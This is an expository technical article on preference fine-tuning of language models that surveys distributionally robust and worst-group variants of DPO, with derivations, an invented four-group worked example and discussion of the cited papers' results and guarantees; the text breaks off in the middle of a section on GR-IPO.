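# Distributionally Robust and Worst-Group Preference Fine-Tuning Across Prompts

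## How preference fine-tuning averages over prompts

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model toward the responses that people prefer. It comes after pretraining, which teaches the model to continue text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations. A person, or another model standing in for one, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes the picked response more likely relative to the other, on average over a large collection of prompts. Some kinds of prompts are rarer than others in this collection, so a model can improve on average while getting worse on a rare kind. Researchers have therefore proposed objectives that replace the average with some form of worst case.

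### Prompts, policies and preference pairs

A prompt, x, is the text to which the model responds. Some theoretical papers call it a context. For example, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) treats fine-tuning as a bandit problem, in which a learner sees a context, picks an action and collects a reward. The policy, π(y|x), is the model's probability distribution over all possible responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference fine-tuning.

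*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that most later work follows or simplifies. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for OpenAI's InstructGPT models and ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings, a network that turns a prompt and a response into a single score r(x,y), and then used reinforcement learning to move the policy toward high scores. Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of them and requests to extract information 1.9%, and over 96% of the dataset was in English.

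A ranking breaks down into pairs, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. To get from pairs to rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y_1 to y_2, and Δ is the lead of y_1 in reward.

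Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The model therefore allows for disagreement, which it needs to do because Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so adding a constant to all the rewards on a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. The derivation of DPO below depends on this.

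### The KL-regularised objective and its solution on one prompt

A policy that maximises reward alone tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those behind the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues mention policies that scatter bold type and emoji through their responses because the learned reward happens to favour them. The standard remedy is a charge for distance from the reference policy. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the two distributions:

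$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot|x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree on the prompt and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy would seldom give. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over the resulting objective from earlier work:

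$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution of training prompts, and β, a positive number, is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. Some developers omit this penalty at some stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a reinforcement learning stage without the KL term, calls the omission common practice, and reports no instability from it. That stage follows a round of preference tuning that does use a reference policy.

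The objective has an exact solution on a single prompt. Fix x and define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). If one puts this expression for the reward into the bracket of the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and the bracket becomes

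$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy on that prompt. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

If the reference policy gives two responses probability 0.5 each and their rewards differ by 1, fine-tuning at β = 0.5 raises the better response's probability to 0.88, with a divergence of 0.33 nats from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the probability rises above 0.9999.

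This solution does not depend on how often the prompt occurs in 𝒟. If a policy could set its responses to each prompt separately, it would reach the optimum for every prompt, however rare. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that helps on one kind of prompt can hurt on another. The compromise between them then depends on how often each kind occurs in 𝒟.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

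Nobody can compute π\* directly for a real language model, since Z(x) sums over every possible response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets round the difficulty by using the solution backwards. Any policy π is the optimal policy for some reward, namely

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and drops out of their difference. What remains is

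$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)}\right].$$

The quantity m is the margin. It measures how much further the policy has moved toward the preferred response than toward the rejected one, relative to where the reference policy stood. In the example with two responses and β = 0.5 the margin comes to 1, exactly the difference in reward. The DPO loss is the average negative log-probability of the choices that the annotators made:

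$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big].$$

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples from the policy during training, which explains much of its appeal. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) report that DPO is still widely used but found it sensitive to its hyperparameters. The worst combinations of β and learning rate left a 4-billion-parameter model performing worse than the checkpoint it started from.

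A policy that has not moved from the reference policy has a margin of zero on every pair, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.693. A margin of 1 lowers the loss on a pair to 0.31, and a margin of −1 raises it to 1.31. If the average loss on a group of prompts exceeds 0.693, fine-tuning has made the policy worse than the reference policy on that group, as measured by this loss.

### Two averages over prompts

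The DPO loss is an average over training pairs, so each kind of prompt counts in proportion to its share of them. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient gives more weight to pairs the policy gets wrong, through a factor σ(−m) that is close to 1 where the policy ranks the responses badly wrong and close to 0 where it ranks them confidently right. But this factor cannot exceed 1, whereas there is no limit on how many more pairs a common kind of prompt can have than a rare one.

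The KL term is also averaged over prompts, so a large divergence on a few prompts adds little to the penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO imposes the KL constraint only implicitly, through the reference model. The DPO loss contains log-ratios for only the two responses in each pair and does not cap the divergence on any particular prompt.

Researchers tend to report divergence as an average too. Rafailov and colleagues compared methods by mean reward and mean KL divergence over a set of test prompts. For the runs with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in this field, they set KL targets from 3 to 12. A policy that diverges by 2 nats on 99% of prompts and by 100 nats on the remaining 1% has a mean of 2.98, below the strictest of those targets, even though it barely resembles the reference policy on one prompt in a hundred. A limit applied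 to each prompt separately would exclude this policy.

### A running example with four prompt groups

A group is any subpopulation of prompts, such as those on one topic, for one task, in one language, or from one kind of user. The table below gives invented average losses on four groups for a policy trained with DPO. They assume one fixed β, since the loss depends on it. The last column converts each average loss L into exp(−L), the typical probability that the policy's margins assign to the annotator's choice.

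| Group | Share of prompts | DPO loss | Contribution to the average | Probability of the annotator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.270 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.22 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.338 | 0.338 | |

The average loss is 0.338, about half the reference policy's loss of 0.693. Group D's loss is more than four times the average. Groups C and D both have losses above 0.693, so on these groups, which make up 3% of prompts, the reference policy fits the annotators' choices better than the trained policy does. Disagreement among annotators cannot explain losses this high, because a margin of zero would give a loss of 0.693 even if they had chosen at random.

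Averaging does little to prevent this outcome. Cutting D's loss from 1.5 to 0.3 would lower the average by 0.012, about the same as cutting A's loss from 0.3 to 0.287. An update that reduced A's loss by 0.02 but doubled D's to 3.0 would still lower the average, to 0.335. The gradient factor gives more weight to each pair in D, but not enough to offset the group's small size. If all pairs within a group had the same margin, the factor would be about 0.26 in A and 0.78 in D, three times as large. But A has ninety times as many pairs, so its summed weight in the gradient would still be thirty times D's.

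Shares this small are common. For the preference tuning of its Instruct models, *Olmo 3* lists 259,922 prompts, of which 6,523 (2.5%) come from the multilingual collection Aya and 1,218 (0.5%) from TableGPT, a set of tasks on tables. But a small share need not mean a high loss. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English and could answer questions about code, even though such prompts were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This evidence is qualitative, but it suggests that not every rare group is neglected. The model does poorly on a rare group when what it learns from the common prompts doesn't generalize to that group, or leads it to prefer the wrong responses there.

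A lower loss also does not reliably mean better responses. Mahadik and colleagues trained models of five sizes under many settings and checked whether a lower held-out DPO loss went with better benchmark scores. Pooled across sizes, the rank correlations were between 0.10 and 0.18, and the setting with the lowest loss scored, on average, about halfway between the best and worst settings. They compared settings rather than groups of prompts, so the finding does not show that D's loss of 1.5 is harmless. But it does mean that if an objective lowers D's loss, we still need to check whether the responses improve.

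One fix is to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes this because average training may overlook minority groups. Another fix is distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimises the largest expected loss over a set of distributions near the training one. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies DRO because the prompts a model receives in use may differ from those in its training data.

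Two questions about both repairs are how much they reduce average performance and when they help. In the example, 90% of prompts belong to a group that is already doing well, and Ramesh and colleagues concede that their worst-case objective may be too conservative and degrade average performance. A separate and harder question is whether a worst case that the developer fixed before training protects against a person who chooses prompts afterwards. The shares 0.90 to 0.01 describe ordinary users, but an adversary who has found group D can send nothing but prompts from that group, or can look for a prompt that belongs to none of the four groups.

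## Which shifts a robust objective guards against

DRO trains a policy against an imagined adversary. The developer first fixes an ambiguity set 𝒰, a set of distributions that usually surrounds the training distribution P. The adversary picks the distribution in this set on which the current policy has the highest expected loss, and training minimises that loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\pi;z)\big].$$

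Here z is one training record and ℓ is its loss, for example the DPO loss. If 𝒰 contains only P, the objective is the ordinary average loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so sets defined that way contain many implausible ones. Later researchers mostly replaced them with neighbourhoods of radius ρ around the observed data.

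A policy's worst-case loss over 𝒰 is an upper bound on its expected loss under every distribution in 𝒰, but gives no guarantee for distributions outside 𝒰. In *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Dong (2026) stresses that the kind of set matters as well as its radius, because each kind permits different shifts.

### Mixtures of named groups

Suppose the developer has sorted the prompts into groups, and let P_g be the distribution of records within group g. The ambiguity set then consists of all mixtures of the groups:

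$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_g \lambda_g P_g \;:\; \lambda_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g \lambda_g = 1\Big\}.$$

The adversary can give the groups any shares λ_g but cannot change the data within a group. Since the expected loss is a weighted average of the group losses, the adversary maximizes it by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In the running example, that is group D, and the worst-case loss is 1.5. GR-DPO, the group-robust version of DPO that Ramesh and colleagues proposed, uses this set of shifts.

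The set has no radius, so a population made up entirely of group D counts as much as one that resembles the training data. But the set does not protect a badly served minority inside a group. If 2% of group A had a loss of 3.0 and the rest had a loss of 0.245, A's average would still be 0.3 and the worst-case loss would still be 1.5.

### Balls that reweight the training prompts

A developer without group labels can instead allow every distribution within some distance of P. With p(x) for the training probability of a prompt and q(x) for the probability that the adversary gives it, the three usual measures of distance are

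$$\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)=\tfrac12\sum_x |q(x)-p(x)|, \qquad \chi^2(Q,P)=\tfrac12\sum_x \frac{(q(x)-p(x))^2}{p(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Mandal and colleagues mainly use the first, total variation, and report some experiments with the second. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses the third, the KL divergence, which here compares two data distributions rather than two policies.

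Total variation measures how much probability moves, regardless of which prompts it moves between. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move a tenth of all prompts from wherever the loss is lowest to wherever it is highest. In the example, moving a tenth from A to D raises D's share from 0.01 to 0.11 and the expected loss from 0.338 to 0.458.

The chi-squared distance rises sharply when a rare group's share grows, because it divides the squared change by the original probability. The same move from A to D would produce a distance of 0.506, five times a limit of ρ = 0.1. Within that limit, the adversary raises D only to 0.044 and uses the remaining distance on C and B. If no share would have to go negative, the worst-case loss is the mean plus √(2ρ·Var), where Var is the variance of the loss. In the example, the variance is 0.0230, so the worst-case loss is 0.406.

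Under a KL ball, the adversary multiplies each group's share by exp(L/τ), where L is that group's loss, and rescales the shares to sum to one. The temperature τ is set so that the KL divergence between the new and original shares equals the budget. For a budget of 0.1 nats, τ is about 0.58, which raises D's share to 0.070 and the expected loss to 0.431.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss on the worst α share of prompts. It is also the worst-case expected loss over all distributions q with q(x) ≤ p(x)/α for every prompt x. Kuhn and colleagues describe the general result that every risk measure satisfying a standard list of axioms and a continuity condition equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. With α = 0.1, no prompt may become more than ten times as common as it was. Groups B, C and D together make up exactly a tenth of the prompts, so the CVaR is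 (0.035 + 0.018 + 0.015)/0.1 = 0.68. Because CVaR needs no group labels, it also reflects the hidden minority inside group A, rising from 0.68 to 1.13 in that variant of the example.

The table shows the adversary's choice for each set, assuming all prompts in a group are equally hard. The last column shows how large the set must be to include a population made up entirely of group D.

| Ambiguity set | A | B | C | D | Worst-case loss | Size that includes D alone |
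|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution only | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.338 | none |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 0.1 | 0.799 | 0.103 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.406 | ρ = 49.5 |
| KL, ρ = 0.1 | 0.793 | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.431 | ρ = 4.61 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.070 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.458 | ρ = 0.99 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.680 | α = 0.01 |
| Mixtures of groups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.500 | always |

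The radii are in different units, so the order of the rows does not rank the methods. But every ball in the table is far too small to include a population made up only of D, let alone a person who sends one prompt repeatedly.

### Prompts that never occur in training

Some of these sets exclude prompts that the training distribution lacks, however large the radius. A review also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) uses "popping" for giving positive probability to a scenario that had none, and "suppressing" for the reverse. Total variation allows both, but KL divergence allows only suppressing because it is infinite when q(x) is positive for a prompt where p(x) is zero. The chi-squared distance is also infinite in that case, and CVaR excludes such prompts because its cap, p(x)/α, is zero.

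The order of the arguments matters for KL. Swapping P and Q gives the version called Burg entropy. The adversary can then move a share ε of all prompts to an unseen prompt with a divergence of only −log(1−ε), so a radius of 0.1 lets it move up to 9.5% of the prompts.

A total variation ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary replace a tenth of the prompts with new ones. The worst-case loss of 0.458 above assumes that the adversary only shifts weight among the four groups. If an unseen prompt had a loss of 5, the worst case would be 0.808. Because the DPO loss has no upper limit, the worst case has none either unless something bounds the policy's margins. In practice, the adversary mostly reweights existing prompts, because nobody has labelled responses to the unseen ones. Mandal and colleagues compute the adversary's weights over the records in each training batch.

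The Wasserstein distance handles new prompts in a more controlled way. It starts from a distance d(x,x′) between individual prompts and charges the adversary for moving probability from one to another. In its simplest form,

$$W_1(Q,P) = \min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\big[d(x,x')\big],$$

where γ ranges over all plans for rearranging P into Q. Suppose an unseen prompt with a loss of 2.0 lies at distance 0.5 from the prompts in group A. A radius of 0.05 lets the adversary move a tenth of all prompts there, which raises the expected loss to 0.508. If the new prompt lay at distance 5, the same radius would pay for only 1% of the prompts. Rarity plays no part in the price, so a rare group close to a common one is cheap to inflate.

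*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes for the radius of the ambiguity set. A radius of zero allows only the observed data, while a radius as large as the greatest distance between any two scenarios lets the adversary put all the probability on any one scenario. With a radius between these extremes, the set can contain quite natural shifts. In numerical tests, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) found that the worst-case distribution was in disconnected pieces under Burg entropy and looked more realistic under Wasserstein distance.

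Those tests did not involve text, where a sensible distance is harder to find. Two prompts that differ only by the word "not" may call for opposite responses, and a question may share no words with its translation. Dong lists a mismatch between transport cost and human similarity among the limitations of robust DPO. A Wasserstein ball therefore protects only against shifts to prompts that are close under the distance the developer chose.

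### Shifted prompts, wrong labels and uncertain rewards

Xu and colleagues write the probability of a preference record as a product of three parts: the distribution of prompts, the distribution of responses to a prompt, and the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other. Their ball is drawn around the joint distribution, so the adversary can shift any of the three parts within its radius. The same is true in the reward-learning stage of Mandal and colleagues, although their aim is to protect against new prompts. The adversary shifts only the prompts in their policy stage, where the policy generates its own responses and no labels are used.

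A record may have a high loss because the policy handles a rare kind of prompt badly or because an annotator picked the wrong response. An adversary that reweights records by their loss gives more weight to both, so it can push training toward fitting the annotation mistakes. Methods that target label noise need a different approach, and one of them gives high-loss records less weight.

That method is Dr.DPO. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, built it to withstand pairs whose preferred and rejected responses are the wrong way round. They replace the average loss with

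$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta'\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-\ell/\beta')\big],$$

where ℓ is the DPO loss of a pair and β′ is a positive number, by default 1. In the gradient each pair gets a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′), so a pair with a high loss counts for less. Wu and colleagues call this a worst case, but their inner problem maximises the log-likelihood of the labels, and the distribution that does this has the lowest loss. Their own toy example has two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and the weights come out at roughly 2 and 0. It is a best case over a KL ball. Kuhn and colleagues note that best-case versions of DRO recover many of the estimators that statisticians use against outliers, which fits the purpose of Dr.DPO well.

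Dr.DPO helps when preference labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue dataset after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 40% of the pairs. With GPT-4 as the judge, Dr.DPO's responses beat the dataset's chosen ones 61.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for DPO's. But the loss does not distinguish a neglected group from a mislabelled one. In the running example with β′ = 1, it multiplies group D's weight by 0.31 and group A's by 1.03. A developer who adopted Dr.DPO to help with rare prompts, because the paper's title includes "distributionally robust", would make the neglect of those prompts worse.

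Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, leave the prompts and responses alone and let the adversary change only the label. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first response, for instance from several annotators' votes. The adversary may replace q with any p that satisfies (p−q)² ≤ ρq(1−q), and chooses the one that contradicts the policy most. Unless p runs into 0 or 1, this adds a simple penalty to the DPO loss:

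$$\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;\times\;|m|.$$

The second factor is the margin between the two responses. With q = 0.7, ρ = 0.1 and a margin of 2 in favour of the first response, the penalty is 0.29 and p falls to 0.56. The method discourages confidence where the annotators disagree. When each pair has a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty is zero and DPO-PRO reduces to DPO.

The experiments support DPO-PRO mainly under extreme noise. Kim and colleagues flipped preferences in the UltraFeedback dataset with probability 0.3 or 0.6 and scored the trained models with a reward model. At 0.6, DPO-PRO's best setting won 24.1% of comparisons with the dataset's chosen responses, against 21.8% for DPO. At that noise level, a response that should be preferred with probability 0.9 is labeled as preferred with probability 0.42, so any method that learns less from the labels should gain. At 0.3,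 all three settings of DPO-PRO won slightly less often than DPO, and Dr.DPO did best, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level. None of these experiments changed the mix of prompts.

The same idea extends to rankings of more than two responses. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) holds the prompt and its list of K candidates fixed and puts a total variation ball around the observed ranking. The robust loss is (1−ρ) times the ordinary loss plus ρ times the loss under the worst ranking. The worst ranking is the reverse of the policy's own, so a single sort finds it without a search over all K! rankings. For two responses, the correction acts only when the policy agrees with the label, because otherwise the observed label is already the worst one.

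Rewards can be uncertain too. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) let the true reward lie anywhere within κ(x,y) of its estimate, with a larger κ for responses that annotators have seldom compared. The worst case lowers every reward by its κ, and the best policy becomes

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\kappa(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

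If κ is the same for all responses to a prompt, it cancels in the rescaling and the policy does not change. This method makes the policy cautious about poorly tested responses but does not help with prompts that are merely rare.

### Is hedging over prompts needlessly conservative?

Kim and colleagues deliberately limit DPO-PRO to shifts in the labels. They argue that an adversary that can also shift the prompts and responses can put weight on very unlikely ones, so that training focuses on cases of no practical relevance and the model improves more slowly on the data it actually encounters. They add that developers control how they collect prompts and generate responses, and that uncertainty about both shrinks as the data grow. In iterative forms of DPO, developers also keep refreshing the prompts and responses. Disagreement and error among annotators, however, persist no matter how many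 labels developers collect.

The argument is right about sampling error. With 10,000 training prompts, the standard error of group D's 1% share is about a tenth of a percentage point, and with a million it is about a hundredth of a point. DRO theory allows for this. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the robust problem becomes the ordinary one if the radius shrinks to zero while the data converge on the true distribution.

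But more prompts from the same population only improve the estimate of the loss on that population. Suppose the model is deployed to a new population in which group D sends 20% of the prompts and the other groups keep their relative sizes. The expected loss rises from 0.338 to 0.561. A total variation ball of radius 0.19 includes this new population, as does a KL ball of radius 0.43 nats. Xu and colleagues start from this kind of shift, in which users differ in region, demographics or language from the people behind the training data.

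Users in a new population may also prefer different responses to the same prompt, and DPO-PRO's label ball covers only small changes in these preferences. If 90% of the original annotators preferred a response, a ball of radius 0.1 includes populations in which at least 80.5% prefer it. The radius must be about 1.8 to include an evenly split population.

Whether these worst-case shifts are irrelevant also depends on who will use the model. KL and chi-squared balls around the training data include no new prompts, so their adversary can only upweight rare prompts already in the data. Some of these are junk, but others may be the only examples of a language that most future users speak, and the two can't be distinguished by their loss. Group labels help because a developer decides which rare prompts matter when defining the groups.

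A developer who can sample prompts from the model's future users should do so, and can then rely on a small radius, as Kim and colleagues suggest. Without such a sample, the radius has to stay large however much training data there is, and the developer has to set it by guessing how different the new users will be.

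## Training for the worst-performing prompt group

GR-DPO, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, is the most direct way to use group labels in preference fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues called the method GRPO, for group robust preference optimization, but that abbreviation now usually means Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning method.

### A game between the policy and the group weights

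Let the training data consist of K groups, where group g has N_g preference pairs and all the groups together have N. The derivation starts from the reward model. Ramesh and colleagues take the average negative log-likelihood of the annotators' choices for each group separately and minimise the largest one:

$$\min_r\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

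Substituting for the reward as in DPO then gives the GR-DPO objective:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\pi), \qquad L_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big].$$

Ramesh and colleagues show that taking the worst case over groups only in the KL-regularised reward objective leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so training has to take it in the preference loss.

A maximum over groups is awkward for gradient descent, since the worst group can switch from one step to the next. An equivalent form replaces it with a weighted average:

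$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{g=1}^{K}\alpha_g L_g(\pi), \qquad \alpha_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g\alpha_g=1.$$

The inner maximum has the same value as before, but the weights can now change gradually. This makes training a zero-sum game in which the policy is updated to lower the weighted loss and an adversary sets the weights to raise it. At an equilibrium, neither side can gain by moving alone, so only groups with the highest loss have positive weight. If training lowered group D's loss in the running example from 1.5 to 0.9 and left C's at 0.9, the two would be tied, and lowering the worst-group loss further would require lowering both.

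Groups can also disagree about the same prompt. Suppose that 80% of the pairs come from people who always prefer one response and 20% from people who always prefer the other. A policy that cannot tell these people apart has a single margin, which is positive for one group when it is negative for the other. DPO converges to a margin of 1.39 in the majority's favour, with losses of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. The worst-group loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where both groups have a loss of 0.693, the same as before fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this problem by including the group in the prompt. In their experiment with survey questions, each prompt names a country and asks for the opinion of its people. The policy can then learn a separate answer for each group, but users must also specify the group in their prompts after training.

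### One training step

The algorithm starts with a weight for every group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick group g with probability N_g/N, pick a pair from it, and compute the loss ℓ = −log σ(m).
2. Multiply the group's weight α_g by exp(η_α·Nℓ/N_g), where η_α is the step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Move the policy's parameters θ by −η_θ·(Nα_g/N_g)·∇ℓ, where η_θ is the learning rate.

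Ramesh and colleagues omit the minus sign from the loss in their description of the algorithm but include it in their proof. Without the minus sign, steps 2 and 4 would both go the wrong way.

The weight update is easiest to follow when it uses every group's average loss. For example, if two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.4 and 1.0, and the step size is 0.5, the update multiplies the weights by exp(0.2) and exp(0.5) to get 0.61 and 0.82. Dividing by their sum gives new weights of about 0.43 and 0.57. If the losses never changed, the second group would have 95% of the weight after ten updates. In practice, training should lower the second group's loss as its weight grows, and the weight stops rising once the two losses are equal.

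The actual algorithm processes one pair at a time, so it has to correct for how often each group appears. If the second group supplies 10% of the pairs, it appears in a tenth of the steps, but N/N_g makes its exponent ten times as large. On average, its weight grows as fast as it would with full information. The same factor in step 4 makes each group's influence on the policy proportional to α_g, regardless of the group's size.

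This correction holds only on average, and a single step can change a group's weight sharply. With a step size of 0.5, one pair from the 10% group with a loss of 1.0 would multiply that group's weight by exp(5), or about 148, raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 after normalization. Rare groups therefore need a much smaller step size.

Ramesh and colleagues include a baseline, which they call importance sampling, that divides each pair's loss by the size of its group. In the running example, it gives each of the four groups a weight of 1/4. This corrects for group size but is not a worst-group method, because group A, with a loss of 0.3, counts as much as group D.

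GR-DPO's weights reflect the sum of all past losses, so a small but persistent gap between two groups eventually moves nearly all the weight. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, use a moving average of each group's loss instead. They train models on maths problems with reinforcement learning, but the weighting rule does not depend on that. If the losses hold still, the weights settle at α_g ∝ exp(ηL_g), which solves a softened version of the adversary's problem:

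$$\max_\alpha\Big\{\sum_g\alpha_g L_g+\tfrac1\eta H(\alpha)\Big\}=\frac1\eta\log\sum_g e^{\eta L_g}.$$

H(α) is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when they are equal. The softened value exceeds the true worst-group loss by at most (log K)/η. In the running example, group D gets 65% of the weight at η = 2 and 94% at η = 5.

Panaganti and colleagues' implementation favours rare groups less than this formula does, because it multiplies each prompt's contribution to the update by exp(ηL_g) but does not divide it by the size of the group. A group's total weight is then its share of the prompts times exp(ηL_g), the same form as the weights under a KL ball. With η = 2, group D would get 9% of the weight instead of 65%. They describe an optional correction for group share in the moving average, and anyone who uses the rule for rare prompts would need that correction or the factor N/N_g.

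### What the convergence guarantee covers

Suppose that the loss is convex in the parameters, lies between 0 and B_ℓ, and has a gradient no longer than B_∇. Suppose also that the parameters stay in a convex set where their length is at most B_Θ. Ramesh and colleagues prove that after T steps the expected worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

$$2\sqrt{\,10\cdot\frac{N}{\min_g N_g}\cdot\frac{B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+K B_\ell^2\ln K}{T}\,}.$$

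The error shrinks as T^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many steps. It also grows as the smallest group gets smaller, through the ratio N/min N_g, which is 100 in the running example. If the algorithm picked each group equally often, K would replace this ratio, and with K = 4 the same guaranteed error would take 1/25 as many steps. Ramesh and colleagues still sampled groups by size because they found that version the most numerically stable.

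The DPO loss is convex if fine-tuning changes only the model's last layer. The log-probability of a response then depends on θ through a linear score ⟨φ(x,y),θ⟩, where φ(x,y) is the output of the frozen layers, and the margin is linear in θ. The proof assumes a uniform reference policy, but the loss is convex for any other reference policy too, because changing the policy only adds a constant to each margin. In this setting, the game has an equilibrium by the standard minimax theorem.

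Fine-tuning a whole language model meets none of these convexity conditions. Ramesh and colleagues trained small added matrices in every layer in their language model experiment, so the guarantee does not apply to that experiment either. The bound also applies to the parameters averaged over all steps, but the algorithm returns the final ones. Finally, the bound compares losses on the training pairs, and for a group with a hundred pairs, a low training loss may just mean that the policy has memorised them.

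### The squared-loss version, GR-IPO

With a single label per pair, the DPO loss always falls as the margin grows. Nothing in the data shows that some people would have chosen differently, so the fit can push the margin toward infinity and the KL penalty loses its grip. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced, gives the margin a finite target instead. GR-IPO applies the worst case over groups to the IPO loss:

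$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_g}\left[\Big(\frac{m}{\beta}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right]=\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{\beta^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_g}\big[(m-\tfrac12)^2\big].$$

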